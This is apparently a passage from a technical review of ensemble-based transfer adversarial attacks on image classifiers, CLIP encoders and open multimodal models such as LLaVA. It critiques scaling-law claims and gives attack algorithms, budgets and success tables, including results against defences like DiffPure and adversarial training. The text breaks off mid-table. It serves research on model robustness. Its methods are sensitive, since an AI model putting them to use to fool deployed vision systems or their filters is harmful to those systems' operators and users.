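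The random choice of surrogates affects results most for small ensembles, where Liu and colleagues acknowledge large variation. An attacker with one surrogate might draw SqueezeNet or a large vision transformer, whereas an ensemble of 64 always contains the same 64 models. An ordinary straight-line fit also gives extra weight to the data points at each end, so an error of 10 percentage points at T = 1 would change the estimated slope by about 1.1 percentage points per doubling. Averaging many random draws at each of the smaller sizes would largely remove this problem, but Liu and colleagues don't state how many ensembles they drew.

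Seven such points give only a loose estimate of the slope. If the residuals are independent and similar in size along the curve, a rough calculation puts the standard error of α between 1.1 and 1.4 points per doubling. An estimate of 8 would then be compatible with a true slope of anywhere from about 5 to 11. The slopes of two targets would have to differ by about 4 points before the difference was clearly more than noise, so the claim that targets of the same architecture share α is almost impossible to test with these data.

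### Other curves that would fit

Liu and colleagues compare their line with no other formula. That matters because a straight line must eventually pass 100%.

Other formulas avoid this. One is a logistic curve, in which log(ASR/(1 − ASR)) is linear in log T. In another, each doubling of T removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* uses a third for a different problem, repeated attempts to get a language model past its safety training. For some models, log(−log Π) is roughly linear in log k, where Π is the success rate and k is the number of attempts. Applied to ensembles, this gives ASR = exp(−cT^(−ν)), with c and ν positive, which approaches 100% without reaching it.

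The following invented curves all start at 20% with one surrogate and reach 70% with 64.

| Formula | T = 4 | T = 16 | T = 64 | T = 256 | T = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log T | 37% | 53% | 70% | 87% | 103% |
| Logistic | 34% | 53% | 70% | 83% | 91% |
| exp(−cT^(−ν)) | 38% | 55% | 70% | 81% | 88% |
| Failures fall by a fixed fraction per doubling | 42% | 58% | 70% | 78% | 84% |

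A straight line fitted to any of the three lower rows at the seven tested sizes would typically miss by 2.3 points or less. The measured misses were more than twice that, so their size gives no reason to prefer the log-linear law. The choice of law hardly matters within the tested range, but it becomes important when extrapolating to several hundred or a thousand surrogates, where the predictions differ by up to 19 points.

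A curve that levels off much earlier is harder to reconcile with the results. For the earlier invented curve, which starts at 20% and approaches 80% with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/T, the best straight line misses by 9.5 points on average, well above the reported errors. But the misses are proportional to the curve's rise, so a rise of 30 points instead of 60 would reduce the average to 4.8 points, which is within the reported range even before adding noise. Such a curve would still produce a recognizable pattern of misses, with the first and last points below the line and most of the middle ones above it. Liu and colleagues describe the plotted trends as clear lines, which makes a pattern that strong unlikely.

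The average loss on the targets also falls linearly with log T, although Liu and colleagues call the decline exponential. If each extra surrogate halved the loss, eight surrogates would leave less than 1% of the loss that one surrogate had. Perhaps they meant that the ensemble must grow exponentially for the loss to fall steadily. They also describe the decline as much tighter than bounds from earlier theoretical work. But the line is fitted to seven measured values and, unlike a bound, guarantees nothing outside them. It must fail when T is large enough, because it then predicts a negative loss.

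### The ceiling and the untargeted test

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the law becomes less useful as the success rate approaches 100%, because the rate then stops reflecting the loss. As the ensemble grows, the target can misclassify an already successful image with more confidence, which lowers the loss but doesn't raise the success rate. A curve that flattens at 97% may therefore be poor evidence of whether extra surrogates are still improving the images. Such flattening is a ceiling effect, whereas saturation, in which gains shrink while many images still fail, would be evidence against the law.

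For untargeted attacks on three targets, Liu and colleagues cut the budget from 8/255 to 2/255, because at larger budgets success easily reaches 100% and the curve goes flat. At 2/255 they again found a roughly linear trend. The saturation at larger budgets fits the 2016 experiments, in which untargeted attacks with only four surrogates nearly always succeeded. An attacker who needs only a wrong answer, and can use a normal budget against an undefended classifier, has little reason to collect 64 surrogates.

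Reducing the budget was sensible because it left room for the success rate to rise, but it also makes a straight line more likely to fit, whatever the true curve is. Many S-shaped curves are nearly straight in the middle, and the logistic curve in the table stays within 2 points of its straight line from 20% to 70%. When experimenters choose settings that keep the success rate away from 0% and 100%, finding straight lines in several of them is therefore weaker evidence for a universal law than it seems.

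### Defended classifiers

In a further experiment, six of the targets had defences. Two of the six were adversarially trained networks, meaning that their training data included adversarial examples. One used examples made with a single large gradient step (FGSM), and the other used examples made on several other networks.

The other four defences clean the image before it reaches the classifier. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is a network trained to remove perturbations so that the classifier's internal features match those of the original image. DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate pictures.

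With the same attack and undefended surrogates, success rose by more than 70% against HGD, more than 30% against DiffPure and more than 20% against the adversarially trained networks. If these are percentage points gained over the full range of ensemble sizes, success rose by at least 12, 5 and 3 points per doubling. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding surrogates is enough to break state-of-the-art defences, including adversarial training.

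The earlier version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion about adversarial training. In it, Liu and colleagues attacked nine models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist adversarial examples. The models included ResNets, ConvNeXts and transformers with various defences. Success stayed about the same however many surrogates the attack used, and Liu and colleagues wrote that the scaling laws "do not hold over adversarially trained models." They explained that these classifiers rely on very different image features from ordinary ones, so the surrogates and the targets no longer come from similar populations. In the bound by Zheng and colleagues, the gap between the populations dominates, and more surrogates of the same kind can't close it.

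The main text of the June 2025 version doesn't discuss the nine RobustBench models. Both results can be correct, because the experiments differed in more than the number of targets. In the earlier one, the attack images were targeted, but any change in the predicted label counted as a success. Robust classifiers often have lower accuracy on ordinary images, and Liu and colleagues noted that many of the nine classified poorly and lost accuracy under small noise. Label changes that would happen with almost any perturbation could hide a small rise in targeted success. The two adversarially trained targets in the later experiment are also a much easier test. Their training methods date from 2016 and 2017, while the RobustBench models use newer ones.

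The list of surrogates also seems to have changed. The earlier 64 included an adversarially trained Inception-v3 and an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on adversarial examples from several networks. The later targets were trained with the same two methods. The latest version describes the surrogates as normally trained and names two families missing from the earlier list, Twins-SVT and NFNet, so Liu and colleagues probably replaced the two robust networks. If those networks had stayed, larger ensembles would have been more likely to contain a close relative of the target, or even the target itself, and the rise in attack success would have meant little.

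The flat result has some support elsewhere. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, three extra surrogates barely helped against an adversarially trained model. *TransferBench* examines ensemble attacks that refine their images with a few queries to the target, and argues that earlier evaluations were too optimistic, partly because they did not consider robust targets or the influence of the choice of surrogates. For now, the evidence suggests that large ensembles of ordinary classifiers help against image cleaning and some older forms of adversarial training, but may add little against stronger robust models.

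### Open multimodal models

Liu and colleagues also gave the images crafted on ImageNet classifiers to three multimodal models with public weights: LLaVA-v1.5-7b, DeepSeek-VL-7b and Phi-3-vision. These models describe a picture in words instead of predicting a label, so GPT-4 read each description and judged whether it mentioned the target object. The attack counted as a failure if the description also mentioned noise, low quality or signs of modification. This test is stricter than the one for classifiers, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

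Success again rose with ensemble size, but the slopes varied widely. All three models had similar values of C, which Liu and colleagues take to mean that they resist attacks from small ensembles well. Phi-3-vision was the hardest to fool. "Deer" was a less effective target than "cat", and Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen unequal numbers of examples of different objects in training.

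A very low starting rate causes the opposite of the ceiling problem. If one, two and four surrogates all fail on nearly every image, the curve must start flat and then bend upwards, because success can't fall below 0%. A straight line through these data would understate the later gains and might predict a negative rate for one surrogate. Similar values of C may then show only that all three models started near zero.

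Liu and colleagues think the results support the view that multimodal training makes models more robust. But the surrogates were ImageNet classifiers, while many multimodal models process images with CLIP encoders, which are trained on captioned images. This population gap between surrogates and targets would likely weaken transfer even if neither kind of network is especially robust. Distinguishing these explanations requires attacks from surrogates closer to the targets, and the same paper later uses CLIP encoders as surrogates against commercial systems.

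### Whether averaged gradients cancel

The choice of optimiser mattered for large ensembles. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several attack algorithms, using "cat" as the target label and averaging success over the hidden classifiers. Variance-reducing methods such as SVRE and CWA gave roughly linear trends. MI-FGSM, the baseline momentum attack, also improved with more surrogates, but it did worse and did not follow the scaling law. Liu and colleagues conclude that the law appears only with algorithms that deal with what they call gradient conflict.

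Gradient conflict occurs when the gradients of different surrogates push the same pixel in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues ran attacks with 1 to 30 surrogates and measured the length of the average gradient after ten steps. With MI-FGSM, this length shrank as the ensemble grew. They write that conflict eventually reduces the gradient to zero and stops the optimisation, and they conjecture that the gradients of normally trained networks point in more or less random directions.

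Some of the shrinking comes from averaging alone. If T gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another, their average is 1/√T times as long as each one, or about 18% as long with 30 surrogates. If the gradients are positively correlated, the average's length levels off above zero as T grows.

MI-FGSM doesn't use this length, however, because it normalises each gradient and takes only the sign of the running record. Multiplying every gradient by 0.001 would leave every step unchanged. So a small average gradient alone can't stop the attack, provided the computer can still distinguish it from zero.

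A sign-based attack uses only the sign of the average gradient at each pixel, and averaging over more surrogates should make that sign correct more often. For example, if a pixel's average gradient over the whole population is one tenth of the standard deviation between surrogates, and the individual gradients are independent and normally distributed, one surrogate gives the right sign 54% of the time. Four surrogates give it 58% of the time, 16 give it 66%, and 64 give it 79%. An ensemble is meant to cancel the quirks of individual surrogates, and going from one surrogate to 64 shrinks the random part of the average to an eighth of its original size while leaving the shared part unchanged.

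The gradient can also vanish in a more troublesome way. Liu and colleagues say that conflict appears when the attack backpropagates through the *sum* of the surrogates' logits, as in their MI-FGSM runs. Suppose 30 surrogates each give "cat" a logit 0.6 higher than its only serious rival. Each surrogate alone gives the rival a probability of about 35%, which leaves plenty of loss to reduce. Summing the logits raises the margin to 18 and lowers the rival's probability to about 0.000000015. In the standard 32-bit format, the computer rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1 and its loss to exactly 0. The gradient then becomes tiny or disappears, although no single surrogate is confident. Normalising can rescale a tiny gradient, but it can't recover one that is exactly zero.

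This would shrink the gradient as T grows, even without any conflict between the surrogates. Whether it happened depends on implementation details, such as whether the code summed or averaged the logits before computing the loss. A small gradient after ten steps might also mean that the attack had nearly finished, since the gradient is small near any low point inside the permitted range. Recording the loss on each surrogate during the attack would help settle the matter, as would repeating the MI-FGSM runs with each surrogate's loss computed separately and then averaged.

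The methods that did better change more than the length of the average gradient. SVRE, short for stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack, first computes the gradient of the full ensemble. It then takes a series of smaller steps on randomly chosen surrogates, using the full gradient to correct for each surrogate's individual bias. CWA aims to minimise

(1/T) · Σ [ L(f_i(p_i), y) + ½(x − p_i)ᵀH_i(x − p_i) ]

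where p_i is the low point of surrogate i's loss nearest to the image x, and H_i is the Hessian of that loss there. The second term is small when x is close to all the low points or when the losses curve gently around them. In practice CWA steps through the surrogates one at a time, normalises each gradient separately, and uses the total movement as its direction. No surrogate can then dominate through the scale of its outputs, and the problem with summed logits doesn't arise. CWA also computes more gradients per step than MI-FGSM, which may account for part of its advantage.

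The optimiser clearly affects how much an attacker gains from a large ensemble, but the evidence that cancellation is the cause is weak. MI-FGSM keeps improving as T grows, which is hard to reconcile with a complete halt. The comparison also doesn't establish that the log-linear law depends on variance reduction, because MI-FGSM's different curve could come from how the attack combined the surrogates' outputs.

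Liu and colleagues found that perturbations looked more like the target object as the ensemble grew, and they take this as a sign that large ensembles exploit features the classifiers share. With all 64 classifiers and a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, the images in the earlier version show fur for "cat", tyres for "car", cargo for "ship", antlers for "deer" and feathers for "bird". These images are only informal evidence, but they are what one would expect if averaging over 64 networks largely removed each network's quirks and left the shared features.

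## Experiments that draw a few models at a time from a large pool

An attacker who uses 64 surrogates at every step needs about 64 times as much computation as one who uses a single surrogate. Drawing a few new models from a large pool at each step avoids much of that computation. Yang and colleagues do this in the Selective Ensemble Attack. With four models per step from a pool of 20, they get about three quarters of the benefit of a full 20-model ensemble with roughly a fifth of the computation. Other researchers have used the same idea with pools of up to 64 CLIP encoders. Success generally rises with pool size, but the gains shrink, partly because some success rates are already close to their maximum.

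### How the Selective Ensemble Attack works

The attack is MI-FGSM with one change. At each step, the attacker picks m of the s models in the pool at random, runs the current image through them and averages their logits. The attacker then uses the gradient of the loss on the averaged logits to update the accumulated gradient g and the image as usual.

If surrogates are like training examples, this is mini-batch training, where each update uses a small random sample of the data.

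The calculation that gave about 18 distinct models for a pool of 20 works for any pool. The expected number is

s · (1 − (1 − m/s)^steps)

For ten steps with four models each, the formula gives these values.

| Pool size (s) | 4 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected distinct models | 4.0 | 11.8 | 17.9 | 22.8 | 26.1 |
| Average steps per model in the pool | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |

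Momentum probably explains why models drawn at different steps work together. At the standard setting μ = 1, the accumulated gradient g keeps the gradient from every earlier step at full weight. The first step therefore depends on only four models, while the tenth and last depends on the sum of ten normalised gradients from about 18 models, nearly the whole pool.

Yang and colleagues explain the benefit by distinguishing between the diversity of models within a step and across steps. In a small test on four defended targets, attacks using the same three surrogates at every step succeeded 30.8% of the time. Drawing three from a pool of four at each step raised this to 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%. Adding a fourth model therefore helped almost as much when each step still used only three.

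Their direct measurements of diversity are less convincing. The cosine similarity between the combined gradients of consecutive steps fell from 0.0023 to 0.0022 when the fourth model was added to the pool. These gradients were already almost at right angles, and such a small change can hardly explain a gain of more than four points.

### Results with a pool of 20

The main experiments used untargeted attacks on 1,000 images, with ten steps and a budget of 16/255. All 20 surrogates were convolutional networks, mostly ResNets, VGGs, DenseNets and dual path networks. The eight targets were two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended models. Two of the defended models were adversarially trained, one used the HGD denoiser, and one used randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image.

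With plain MI-FGSM (MI), four fixed surrogates had an average success rate of 72.6%. Drawing four of the 20 surrogates in the pool at each step raised it to 88.4%, and using all 20 at every step raised it to 93.2%. The gains were largest on the transformers, although the pool contained none. Success on Swin rose from 52.0% to 78.6% and then 87.4%. Inception-v4, a convolutional network, had less room to improve, and success on it rose from 89.7% to 97.7% and then 99.3%.

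Going from four surrogates to 20 is about 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5), so the full ensemble gained about 8.9 points per doubling. That figure depends heavily on which four surrogates are used as the starting point. In another experiment in the paper, a different set of four averaged 34% on the six targets that both experiments share, compared with 67% for the four used here.

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven refinements of the attack, including variance tuning (VT) and SSA. NI computes the gradient one step ahead, and PGN searches for flat regions of the loss. Before computing the gradient, SI scales the image's pixel values, TI shifts the image and DI randomly resizes it. The last column below gives the share of the four-model attack's failures that disappear when the attack uses all 20 models.

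| Technique | Four fixed | Four drawn from 20 | All 20 | Gain from 4 to 20 (points) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 20.6 | 75% |
| NI | 74.9% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 17.9 | 71% |
| SI | 74.9% | 87.4% | 92.7% | 17.8 | 71% |
| TI | 79.0% | 90.1% | 94.5% | 15.5 | 74% |
| VT | 85.9% | 91.9% | 96.4% | 10.5 | 74% |
| DI | 86.5% | 90.6% | 96.8% | 10.3 | 76% |
| SSA | 92.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% | 5.1 | 69% |
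| PGN | 92.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% | 4.7 | 66% |

Adding 16 surrogates removes 75% of MI's failures and 69% of SSA's, and the figure is between 66% and 76% for all eight techniques. MI gains four times as many percentage points as SSA, but SSA starts at 92.6% and can't gain more than 7.4 points. The small gains in the lower rows are therefore mostly a ceiling effect.

If every doubling of the number of surrogates removes the same share of the remaining failures, that share is about 37% to 46%, depending on the technique. A constant share gives one of the curves that could replace the log-linear law without ever passing 100%. But the table has only two full-ensemble sizes for each technique, so it can't establish the shape of the curve between them.

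### Where the gains slow down

Yang and colleagues also enlarged the pool from 4 to 40 models, using MI and four models per step. Success rose quickly up to 20 models and more slowly after that. They attribute the slowdown to saturation, but there are two simpler explanations.

With only ten steps, part of a larger pool goes unused. Doubling the pool from 20 to 40 raises the expected number of distinct models from 17.9 to 26.1, only a little over half a doubling. The success rate is also already high. If each doubling of distinct models kept removing the same share of failures as it did between 4 and 20, going from 20 to 40 would add only about 2.3 points, compared with 15.8 for going from 4 to 20. The curve would bend sharply even without saturation. Running 40 steps instead of ten would help separate these explanations, because the attacker would then use about 39 of the 40 models on each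 image.

*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) gives better evidence of saturation. It tests random ensembles that grow one model at a time to 20 against XCiT-nano, a small transformer. The transferability score rose a great deal over the first few models and negligibly beyond five. Three carefully selected models scored higher than all 20 together, so the flattening can't be explained by the score reaching its maximum. However, the experiment had only one target, and the score is not an attack success rate. The flattening may be due more to mixing good surrogates with poor ones than to ensemble size.

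### What each surrogate costs

In the runs with a pool of four models, crafting 1,000 images with MI took 3.1 minutes with two models per step, 4.6 with three and 5.4 with all four. Each additional model added a little over a minute on average. With SSA or VT, which compute many gradients per model, each additional model added about 28 minutes.

These running times suggest that adding surrogates is more efficient than some refinements. SSA with four fixed surrogates took 113 minutes and succeeded 92.6% of the time. Plain MI with all 20 succeeded 93.2% of the time and should take about 27 minutes, based on Yang and colleagues' estimate that the full ensemble takes five times as long as four models.

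With MI, an attack that drew two models per step from a pool of 20 succeeded 82.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for an attack using four fixed models. The two attacks took about the same total time, including the time to load models. With VT, the two-model attack did two points better and took 59 minutes instead of 114. With DI, the four fixed models did slightly better, at 85.8% against 85.2%.

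The attacker still has to store the whole pool. Twenty models take up about 4.9 gigabytes, a fifth of the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Loading models only when they are needed takes 3.7 seconds per model on average, or about 133 seconds for nine changes of four models. An attacker who handles the images in many batches would have to repeat this loading for each batch, unless every batch goes through one step before the models change. With MI, peak memory was 14.1 gigabytes for the four-from-20 attack and 18.4 for four fixed models. But the same four fixed models needed only 14.7 gigabytes with NI, which does nearly the same computation, so the difference between the two MI attacks may not mean much.

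Yang and colleagues also compared random drawing with SVRE, SMER, CWA and a method called AdaEA that weights the models by their contribution.

| Method (with MI) | Success rate | Minutes | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four drawn from 20 at each step | 88.4% | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| SMER | 80.4% | 92.9 | 21.9 |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 36.8 | 15.5 |
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 88.7 | 19.1 |
| CWA | 73.2% | 9.1 | 20.1 |

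The elaborate methods each used four fixed models, while random drawing used about 18, so the comparison doesn't hold the number of surrogates equal. It still reflects an attacker's actual options, because downloading the extra classifiers is easy.

Random drawing works less well with SVRE and SMER. In the pool of four, drawing three models per step with plain MI matched the full ensemble. With SVRE, it recovered 60% of the difference between three fixed models and all four, and with SMER only about a quarter. Both methods already take a series of small steps on randomly chosen surrogates, so a second round of sampling may add less.

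How the models are drawn makes a modest difference. With two models per step, independent draws use about 13 of the 20 models on average. Going through the whole pool without repeats uses all 20 and raised success from 83.5% to 85.5% without extra computation. A method that learned which models to select did no better than random selection, at 83.0%. The outcome of the random draw also matters little, since the success rate on each target had a standard deviation of one point or less over ten repeats with a small pool.

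### X-Transfer: one perturbation for every image

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) draws from a pool to solve a different problem. It looks for a single perturbation that works on any image and against any CLIP encoder. A CLIP model converts images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and places matching pairs close together. It can then classify an image without special training by comparing it with phrases such as "an image of a ship" and picking the closest, which is called zero-shot classification.

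The attack tries to make the embedding of each perturbed image as unlike the embedding of the original as possible. The perturbation budget is 12/255. The optimisation makes one pass over ImageNet in batches of 1,024 images, which is roughly 1,250 steps for the usual training set of about 1.28 million images. In each step, the attacker does the following.

1. Add the current perturbation to every image in the batch.
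2. Give each encoder i in the pool the score Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ), and select the m encoders with the highest scores.
3. Average the losses of those encoders, and move the perturbation by 0.5/255 at each pixel value in the direction that lowers the average.
4. Clip the perturbation to the budget, and update Rᵢ and nᵢ for the selected encoders.

Here nᵢ is the number of times the attacker has selected encoder i, n is the total number of selections, and Rᵢ is a running average of the encoder's loss. The loss is the similarity between the original and perturbed embeddings, so it stays high while the perturbation fails. The score is therefore higher for encoders that are hard to fool or that the attacker has rarely selected. This rule, the upper confidence bound, comes from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts.

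The bandit rule contributes less than the pool itself. A perturbation made on one fixed encoder had an average success of 48.4% in zero-shot classification. With a pool of 16, random selection reached 66.9% and the bandit rule 69.2%, so random selection alone provided almost nine tenths of the gain. The rule may add little because it continues to explore the whole pool. After 1,250 steps with four of the 16 encoders at a time, the second term of the score is still about 0.23, which is large when similarity can't exceed 1.

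With the pool fixed at 16 encoders, selecting one per step worked about as well as using all 16. The computation took 0.3 GPU-days (days of computation on one graphics processor) with one encoder per step, 2.3 with four, 2.5 with eight, 7.6 with twelve and 8.0 with 16. Huang and colleagues expect computing time to be roughly proportional to the number of models per step, and attribute the irregularities to loading times, communication between processors and differences in encoder size. The attacker runs this computation only once, since the finished perturbation can be added to any image.

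Yang and colleagues lost almost five points by drawing four models per step instead of using all 20, while in X-Transfer even one model per step was nearly enough. The number of steps probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues took ten steps, so each model was used twice on average. X-Transfer took 1,250, so even with one encoder per step, each of its 16 encoders was used about 78 times.

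### Gains per doubling with up to 64 encoders

Huang and colleagues measure success as a relative loss of performance:

(s_clean − s_adv) / s_clean

Here s_clean is the model's score on ordinary images and s_adv is its score on the perturbed ones. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, success is 75%. The same formula works for captions and answers to questions. The highest possible success is often below 100%. On a balanced test with ten classes, an encoder that labels every image "ship" is still right 10% of the time. If its accuracy on ordinary images was 95%, success can't go much above 89%.

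The first row of results below is an average over nine hidden encoders and eight datasets. The second leaves out CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, where success was already between 87% and 98% with a pool of 16. The last two rows are averages over four open multimodal models (OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2) with two datasets per task.

| Pool size | 1 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
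|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models per step | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Zero-shot classification, all datasets | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Zero-shot classification, five datasets | 30.8% | 56.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Image captioning | 18.7% | 30.1% | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| Answering questions about images | 21.4% | 28.6% | 36.9% | 35.6% |

Going from one encoder to 16 is four doublings, so the gains in percentage points per doubling are as follows.

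| Task | 1 to 16 | 16 to 32 | 32 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, all datasets | 5.2 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Zero-shot classification, five datasets | 6.3 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Image captioning | 2.8 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Answering questions about images | 1.8 | 8.3 | −1.3 |

Across all eight datasets, the gains shrink steadily. Without the three nearly saturated datasets, the gains don't shrink until the last doubling, which adds less than half as much as the one before. A ceiling can't easily explain that drop, because success is still only 66%. Targeted perturbations, which try to make the encoder match every image to a text chosen by the attacker, show a similar pattern. Their average success rose from 75.8% with 16 encoders to 79.7% with 32, but only to 80.4% with 64.

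In captioning, by contrast, all eight attack results improved between 32 and 64 encoders, and the gains per doubling grew. Question answering became slightly less vulnerable on average. Five of its eight results fell, including all four on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people. LLaVA's fell from 45.6% to 40.3%. Success with the same perturbations can therefore look saturated on one task and far from saturated on another.

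The number of models per step also rose with pool size, from 4 to 16, which quadrupled the number of gradients. If this had any effect, it should have helped the larger pools, so it can't explain the slowdown.

The mix of encoders changed too. Vision transformers made up half of the 16-encoder pool and 23 of the 32 encoders in the middle pool, and seven of the nine target encoders were transformers. The middle pool also contains three pairs of encoders that appear to have been saved one epoch apart in the same training runs, so it offers less variety than 32 independent encoders would. The largest pool adds close relatives of some targets, such as a bigger version of the target EVA-CLIP encoder, but gained only two points in zero-shot classification. Huang and colleagues don't report run-to-run variation for these results, so the two-point gain could be partly chance.

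Success did not seem to level off for two other types of perturbation. With a limit on the total size of the change (its L₂ norm), it rose from 74.0% to 82.9% and then 89.7% as the pool grew. With a visible patch, it rose from 49.9% to 55.9% and then 96.0%. But in both cases, Huang and colleagues penalised size less as the pool grew, and the weight on patch size was a third as large for the largest pool as for the smallest. The higher success may just reflect bigger perturbations, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of the number of surrogates.

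The benefit of a larger pool also depends on the objective. Huang and colleagues replaced their simple similarity loss with the loss from ETU, an earlier attack designed for CLIP. ETU's own perturbation, made on a single encoder, had an average success rate of 49.8%. Using its loss with the pool of 16 gave 48.2%, so the 15 additional encoders did not improve the result. The comparison somewhat favours the single encoder, which came from OpenAI, as did five of the nine targets, but it still shows that a larger pool doesn't help every attack.

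### Whether plain averaging keeps working

Liu and colleagues argue that attacks like MI-FGSM stall in large ensembles because the gradients cancel, and that the log-linear law appears only with methods such as CWA that address the cancellation. But Yang and colleagues used MI-FGSM with simple averages of the logits, and success kept improving up to 20 models at every step. Huang and colleagues averaged losses without correcting for conflicting gradients, and their fixed ensembles did best with all 16 encoders, the largest size they tried.

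These results, like Liu and colleagues' own MI-FGSM runs, rule out the strongest version of the claim, that averaging stops working altogether. The remaining disagreement is about whether averaging falls behind other methods as the ensemble grows.

CWA did no better than averaging overall in Yang and colleagues' tests. Combined with MI, it had a success rate of 73.2%, against 72.6% for averaging. It did better on the two convolutional targets and worse on Swin and the adversarially trained networks. Combined with TI, its success rate was 65.1%, against 79.0% for averaging. All of these runs used only four surrogates, so we can't tell from them which method is better with 20 or 64.

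The experiments also differ in almost every setting that could matter.

| | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Targeted | Untargeted | Untargeted |
| Budget | 8/255 | 16/255 | 12/255 |
| Steps | 40 | 10 | About 1,250 |
| Perturbation | One per image | One per image | One for all images |
| Surrogates | ImageNet classifiers | ImageNet classifiers | CLIP encoders |
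| Most models in one step | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| What the attack averages | Losses, with CWA's corrections | Logits | Losses |

Several differences could reconcile the results. A targeted attack needs all the surrogates to agree on one label, so they can conflict more than in an untargeted attack. Liu and colleagues found very small average gradients after ten steps, but Yang and colleagues' attack ends at ten steps, so a stall at that point would not affect it. Yang and colleagues also ran CWA with its default settings, so it may need more than ten steps to show its advantage. Finally, they averaged the logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients that summed logits can cause.

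Yang and colleagues ran one targeted test, with 100 steps and a pool of four models. Drawing three models per step instead of fixing three raised average success on four adversarially trained networks from 22.1% to 33.1%. The paper defines success as misclassification and gives no separate definition for this test, so these figures may not be the rates at which the targets gave the chosen label. A test with a pool of four also can't show what happens with large ensembles. To settle the question, someone would have to run averaging and CWA side by side on 4, 20 and 64 surrogates, for both targeted and untargeted attacks, with the same budget and enough steps for both methods to converge.

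## Experiments on which surrogates are used, not how many

Two ensembles of the same size can have very different success rates. In Yang and colleagues' untargeted tests, with the attack, budget and number of steps unchanged, attacks built on different sets of four surrogates fooled the same six targets 34% to 72% of the time. The choice of surrogates matters most when the target belongs to a type of network that the ensemble lacks. Adding a near copy of a network already in the ensemble usually helps less than adding a different one, although retraining a single network can make it a far better surrogate.

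### One family or four

Yang and colleagues built four ensembles, each from a single model family, and a fifth with one member from each family (ResNet-101, VGG-11, DenseNet-161 and DPN-131). The attacks on all five used MI-FGSM with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on 1,000 images. The published averages cover eight targets. Two of these, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, are also surrogates in the VGG and DenseNet ensembles, whose attacks fool them 99.9% of the time. Leaving both out for every ensemble gives a fairer comparison.

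| Surrogates | All eight targets | Six targets | Six targets, with only three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 13, 16, 19 | 65.6% | 55.2% | 49.8% |
| DPN-68, 98, 107, 131 | 73.0% | 67.4% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101 | 73.3% | 65.6% | 59.3% |
| DenseNet-121, 161, 169, 201 | 76.5% | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| One from each family | 78.5% | 71.9% | 65.5% |

The mixed ensemble does best, but it leads the DenseNets by 2 points, a small margin for 1,000 images. The same lead does appear, though, when the attack also uses TI, which shifts the image. The mixed ensemble replaces three DenseNets with a ResNet, a VGG and a DPN, all from families that did worse by themselves. Success rose anyway, so variety itself probably helped.

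Picking a good family mattered more than mixing families. The DenseNets beat the VGGs by almost 15 points on the six targets. But an attacker who can't test the target doesn't know which family will work best on it. Choosing one of the four families at random would average 64.5%, about 7 points less than the mixed ensemble.

Members of the same family are still far from interchangeable. Going from three surrogates to four added between 4 and 6.3 points within a family and 6.4 points in the mixed ensemble. These gains depend on which three networks were in the smaller ensemble, so the differences between them are too small to rank the families. The gains do show that adding a ResNet of a different depth to three other ResNets can help.

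Using more surrogates also helped more than mixing them did. The full ensemble of 20 convolutional networks, which includes all four members of the mixed ensemble, averaged 91.2% on the same six targets, 19 points above the best set of four. But careful selection can matter more than the number of surrogates, as in the 2023 experiment on one small transformer, where three chosen surrogates beat all 20.

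### A surrogate of a new type

Yang and colleagues also started with three convolutional networks (ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11) and tried four candidates as the fourth surrogate. Two of the targets below, DeiT-B and PiT-B, are transformers.

| Fourth surrogate | MobileNet-v2 | DPN-131 | DeiT-B | PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 94.7% | 58.8% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 97.5% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
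| DenseNet-201 | 96.9% | 97.3% | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 97.1% | 95.9% | 84.4% | 77.9% |
| CaiT-S (transformer) | 96.8% | 96.1% | 93.8% | 84.0% |

The first row uses the same three networks at every step, while the other four draw at random from a pool of four models, so those four are best compared with one another. With the pool size fixed, choosing CaiT-S instead of ResNet-50 raised success on DeiT-B by 30 points and on PiT-B by 14. The choice changed success on the convolutional targets by less than 2 points, partly because success was already close to 100%. CaiT-S also did much better than ViT-B against DeiT-B, partly because CaiT builds on DeiT's design and training recipe.

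Zheng and colleagues ran the opposite test, removing whole types of surrogate from a large collection. They trained each of five pretrained networks for another 40 epochs at a fairly high learning rate and saved the weights after every epoch, which gave them 200 surrogates. Their attack, DRAP, uses one surrogate per step and searches for an image that still fools each surrogate after small additional changes. The attacks were untargeted with a budget of 4/255, and the 31 targets fell into four groups. The table gives success on the group of targets that matches the removed type.

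| Type removed | Networks removed | Success before | Success after | Drop (points) |
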